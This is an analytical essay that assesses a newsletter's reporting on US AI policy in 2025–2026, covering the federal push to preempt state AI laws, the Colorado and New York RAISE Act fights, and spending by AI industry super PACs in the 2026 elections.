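Bullock has the stronger argument, but he is a little unfair when he writes that supporters of the other side often ignore the *Ross* majority. Perault and Ramaswamy discuss it at length and admit that it narrowed the doctrine. They also point out that six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and that the court stressed that pork farmers could choose to leave California's market, which an open-source developer cannot do. a16z has since become less confident about the courts. *The Evidence Gap*, which it published, argues that judges lack the evidence to weigh the costs and benefits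 of state AI laws, and asks policymakers to supply it.

None of this proves that the White House took the idea from a16z. The draft had only a few words on interstate commerce, the doctrine is much older than the firm, and The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) had raised a similar constitutional objection a week before a16z did. But Hashim's guess was reasonable, since Bullock also presumed that the draft referred to a16z's version.

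Another passage in the draft, which blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", can be traced more clearly to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. In October Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". The draft also gave him a role in choosing which state laws to challenge.

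### The order Trump signed

Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz beside him in the Oval Office. The final text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the draft's task force, list of state laws, funding conditions and work for the two commissions. It drops the passage about regulatory capture and an attack on California's SB 53, but still criticises Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The draft used the commerce argument only as a ground for lawsuits, while the signed order also lists it among the three main reasons for acting against the states.

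The White House also narrowed the law it planned to propose to Congress. Both versions of the order directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but the signed version bars them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or the government's use of AI. This addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But the exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force may still sue over a state child safety law.

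Bullock thought the threat to funding was the part most likely to affect state laws. It applied to broadband programme money not meant for building networks, an estimated $21 billion or more. In a similar case over immigration, a federal court had just ruled that the Transportation Department could not add its own conditions to grants. Even so, a state might drop a bill to avoid years in court over the money. California and New York can afford that risk, but small rural states, many of them Republican, may not be able to.

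### The arguments over preemption

Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). His administration argues that a patchwork would slow American companies and cause the country to lose its lead over China. a16z adds that compliance hurts startups most, and cites a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 per cent and large companies' by less than 5 per cent.

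The burden on startups is a good objection to laws like Colorado's, which regulated companies that use AI as well as those that build it, but a poor one to SB 53, which puts most of its duties on the largest developers. Supporters of preemption also often cite the 1,000 or more AI bills that states considered in 2025, but most bills never become law. By a16z's own count, states enacted just over 100 AI laws in 2024.

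Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, called preemption without a sensible federal framework "an amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. Hashim expressed a similar view in Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. He wrote that the fight should continue because "almost everyone agrees" that federal rules are better than state ones, but that Congress should not remove state laws without replacing them with something meaningful.

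Some Republicans defended the states' right to make their own AI laws, whatever Congress did. Federal rules still have wide support, and a state can want them while also wanting to keep its own laws. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

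### Hashim's predictions and the events of 2026

Hashim wrote on 3 December 2025 that preemption without a meaningful federal substitute was "dead in the water". His assessment has held in Congress so far. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts to override state laws were still an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute.

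The executive branch, however, acted against state laws without waiting for a substitute. Trump signed his order eight days after Hashim's article, which also counts against the prediction that he would become wary of the industry's advice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have led the state to act sooner, but Governor Jared Polis had long wanted to change the law and had even supported the moratorium. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's original one, although the state had already repealed it, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

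Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department backed xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the litigation task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law. Earlier that month, the Justice Department had announced a new task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil AI cases, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

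The White House has also pressured state lawmakers directly. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*, a legislator named Nicola describes writing an eleventh version of a deepfake bill to meet the White House's objections. Such pressure can weaken a state law without preemption, a possibility Hashim's prediction did not account for.

His second prediction was that the industry would have to concede far more in the next round, and the bills in Congress have moved in that direction. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), compared with the ten years first proposed for the moratorium. In return,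 the leading developers would have to report to the government, pay penalties for breaking key rules and submit to outside audits, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues explain in *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The audit requirement is stricter than California's SB 53, which requires none. But two members of Congress wrote these terms, and the industry may not have accepted them. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

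Nobody has tested Hashim's view that a moratorium on extreme-risk laws alone would have passed. The closest test is the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the companies that use AI. This is close to the deal Hashim proposed in October 2025, which he wrote "could actually pass". The bill hasn't passed yet, even though it is narrow and has sponsors from both parties. But it is a poor test of his view, because it needs 60 votes in the Senate and the moratorium needed only 50.

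The bill may also end up preempting much less. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), so Trahan's version now has a better chance of passing than anything like the moratorium.

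## Reporting on AI super PACs

Eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, a16z and several allies announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and affiliated non-profits with more than $100 million to influence who would sit in the next Congress. The other founding backers were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Hashim responded the next day, 26 August 2025, in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. He wrote that the aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". He argued that the network was modelled on Fairshake, which spent about $135 million in 2024 to help politicians friendly to the cryptocurrency industry.

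### The Fairshake method

Hashim took the comparison from the Wall Street Journal, and the two networks also share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future. A network using this method first raises a huge sum and publicizes it. It then supports friendly candidates in both parties, many of whom would win anyway, and attacks a few opponents on whatever subject will hurt them most. Many of Fairshake's advertisements did not mention crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies. Other politicians see this and decide that opposing the industry isn't worth the risk. Deterring them requires no extra spending, but it works only as long as they believe the money can end a career.

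Hashim thought Fairshake had proved that it could. It had won almost all its races, and the new Congress was already passing bills the crypto industry wanted. The win rate is weak evidence, because Fairshake tends to back candidates who are already likely to win. Molly White, who tracks the tech industry's political spending, calls this a "back the winners" strategy (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in 2026 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The crypto bills are better evidence, although a Republican Congress might have passed them anyway.

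Leading the Future's co-leaders, Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and that their network would be "the counterforce". The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to Fortune (2026).

### Lehane and OpenAI

Hashim also linked the network to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had directed much of the political work of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major Fairshake donor. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Lehane took part in early conversations about promoting industry-friendly AI policies. The freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky later interviewed 18 people for a profile of Lehane, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Lapowsky wrote that he had started Fairshake and contributed to the creation of Leading the Future.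 OpenAI referred questions about the network to the network, which did not reply.

On 1 June 2026, after employees had complained, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, in which it denied directing Leading the Future or having any visibility into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* countered with text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI. Leamer had written in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied that it, Brockman or his wife Anna had given to Build American AI, and said that Lehane was consulted at the start but had no current involvement.

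These denials may well be true. The Brockmans had given $25 million to Leading the Future, and Leamer also wrote that the super PAC funds Build American AI, so he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. No public record can settle this, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors. The messages are still good evidence that a senior person in the network regarded OpenAI as an influential backer. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, said congressional offices also routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants.

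### Targeted Victory and American Resolve

Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. In December 2025, Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* described the network's ties to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Moffatt co-founded the firm and now works for its parent company. Leamer used to be a vice-president there. Jill Barclay, the president of Build American AI, and Josh Arnold, an a16z lobbyist, are also former executives of the firm.

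Some of this is on public record. Company filings name Barclay as president, and Arnold is registered to lobby for a16z on AI. But apart from Moffatt's job, the connection to Targeted Victory is mostly that these people used to work there. Political consultants often hire former colleagues, and Transformer cited no payment from Leading the Future to the firm. Election filings might not reveal such a payment. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

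Hashim found firmer evidence of payments to Targeted Victory at a different organisation, American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) non-profit that a vice-president of the firm set up in 2022. Leamer had long spoken for the Digital First Project, which he described to Transformer as "a project within" American Resolve. According to the tax filings Hashim read for Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, American Resolve paid Targeted Victory $200,405 of the $266,405 it spent in 2022, and $344,038 of the $399,473 it spent in 2023. The group recorded no payroll spending in its first year, and a partner at the firm now runs it.

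Hashim had good reason to question how independent Leamer's advocacy was, but the payments were made before the AI campaign, while Digital First was running advertisements against TikTok. The headline's present tense also goes further than the filings, because the 2024 filing doesn't break down where the money went. Leamer did not give Hashim a list of donors and replied that Transformer's own funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer printed his statement and linked to its list of donors, which answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about bias.

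### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In one week in December 2025, Think Big spent $118,350 against him. Its first advertisement attacked the bill, so the network was initially more open about its motives than Fairshake. Later advertisements used Fairshake's approach and accused Bores of helping the immigration agency ICE with deportations, based on his past work at the software company Palantir. Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

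Transformer published one of its biggest scoops the week the first advertisement appeared. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53, according to two people who had seen her edits. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) then covered the rewrite and credited Transformer with the story.

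The legislature's bill was considerably stricter than Hochul's version. It banned the release of models that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's version had no such ban and capped fines at $1 million. Its main duties also applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whereas the legislature's bill covered any company that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training.

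One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The timing fits, because Hochul had to decide on the bill by 20 December, when the vote on Bores was still six months away. She also faced re-election in 2026. Lapowsky's sources added that her proposal went beyond what New York's tech lobby, Tech:NYC, had requested. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations have no impact on government decisions.

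But $118,350 is a small sum in New York politics, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought Hochul $250,000. If the network frightened her, the more likely reason was the $100 million it had announced in August, and the date of the advertisement would then be weak evidence of the advertisement's influence. Other groups were pressing her too. The a16z-backed American Innovators Network had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. The American Prospect reported that the group was sending New Yorkers text messages against the bill and that Conway had donated to Hochul's campaign. Hochul could also have preferred, on the merits, a text that the largest developers already had to follow in California. Drafts from before the advertisement would help show whether she had already planned the rewrite.

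Lapowsky presented the super PAC's influence as one source's guess. Two months later, Veronica Irwin wrote in Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* that New York had weakened the bill "apparently at the behest of those same Silicon Valley titans", a more definite claim than Transformer's evidence supported.

Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposal became the base of the law, but legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. Lapowsky's source who described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it" had therefore been too pessimistic. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and explain in their safety plans how they will handle risks. A new state office monitors AI development. Fines reach $1 million for a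 first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP. By June 2026, Leading the Future had spent millions against the RAISE Act's sponsor and then endorsed the act.

### Public First and Meta

Supporters of AI regulation built a similar network a few months after Leading the Future. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is tied to three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Transformer called the non-profit "a dark money group" and noted that federal contractors may not give directly to super PACs. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the non-profit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition has limited practical effect because the group can spend more of its other money on campaigns.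 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network.

Meta has paid for its own super PACs in Texas and California, and with Google it backs another that focuses on California's legislature (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $1.9 million in spending by Meta up to 22 June, compared with $26.3 million by Leading the Future.

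In March 2026, Irwin compared the two main networks in Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Leading the Future's American Mission had spent $1.77 million on three Republicans who won their primaries: Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Public First's Jobs and Democracy had spent $1.62 million on one Democrat, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won narrowly. Irwin concluded that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own", while Public First was spending where money "might actually tip the scales".

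The description suits the two Texans, who each won more than half the vote, but Buckhout led by only five points. Foushee's narrow win doesn't show that the money made the difference either. Irwin did criticise Public First, noting that two of its Texas candidates had hardly any public record on AI. In the same newsletter, Irwin questioned Bores's account of leaving Palantir over its work for ICE. Bores had reportedly cited burnout and travel at the time, and he kept some of the company's shares until January 2026. Irwin also quoted a former colleague who remembered no "bad blood". A month earlier, Transformer had reported that an Anthropic employee was the only funder of a new pro-Bores PAC up to the end of 2025.

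Transformer published facts that hurt both sides, but it was harder on Leading the Future. Hashim called the industry's tactics "dirty", and the publication ran two investigations into the network's staff and their other organisations. Its newsletter items on Public First were shorter and mainly covered donations and spending. This difference was defensible in early 2026, because Leading the Future had started first and had much more money.

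By summer, groups that Transformer classed as "pro-safety" had outspent those it classed as "pro-innovation". The classification comes from a campaign finance tracker, based on federal filings, that Transformer launched in March. In April, the tracker listed $8.15 million in spending by pro-innovation groups and $3.56 million by pro-safety groups (Transformer, 2026). By late June, Fortune (2026) reported from the same tracker that pro-innovation groups had spent $22 million and pro-safety groups nearly $28 million. Irwin's March description of Leading the Future as "the goliath" no longer matched Transformer's spending figures, although the network still had more money in reserve.

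### The $100 million

Hashim's launch article said Leading the Future was starting with more than $100 million "in funding". Donors had paid in only about half of that by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). In the first week of March, Transformer published two very different totals, with Lapowsky writing that the network had raised $125 million in 2025 and Irwin putting its funds at more than $50 million.

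In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that the main super PAC's filings listed receipts of only $75.8 million by the end of June. The higher figure probably included pledges or money for affiliates. Four people had given almost all of the super PAC's money. a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, contributed $25 million each, and the Brockmans contributed $25 million between them.

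Transformer was more sceptical about another $100 million push, by the pro-Trump AI group Innovation Council Action. For *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, Transformer searched federal records for election spending by the group and found none. The same check on Leading the Future would have shown readers how much of its announced money had arrived.

### The 2026 elections

Bores lost his primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 39 to 35 per cent with most votes counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The candidate with more AI money behind him lost, but it is hard to tell how much either side's spending mattered, because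 Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and already led Bores by 47 to 31 per cent in a January prediction market that Hashim quoted in Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

Hashim had written then that the attack on Bores "could backfire" by helping him stand out. The attack did make him nationally known, but he still lost. Irwin had predicted in February that if Bores lost, other Democrats would become more fearful of AI regulation. They had little reason to, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also reported no sign that future candidates would abandon the issue.

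Most of Leading the Future's candidates won in the other primaries. CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates the group backed, with one defeat and two votes still to come. That record is much less impressive than it sounds, for the reason Irwin had given in March.

The November midterms went badly for the network. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Buckhout, one of the three primary winners from March, also lost. Public First had mixed results, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported with $960,000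 in an Alabama primary lost in November.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Voters were also hostile to the industry itself, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. The candidates it supported in those seats will still take office in January, and some may feel indebted to it.
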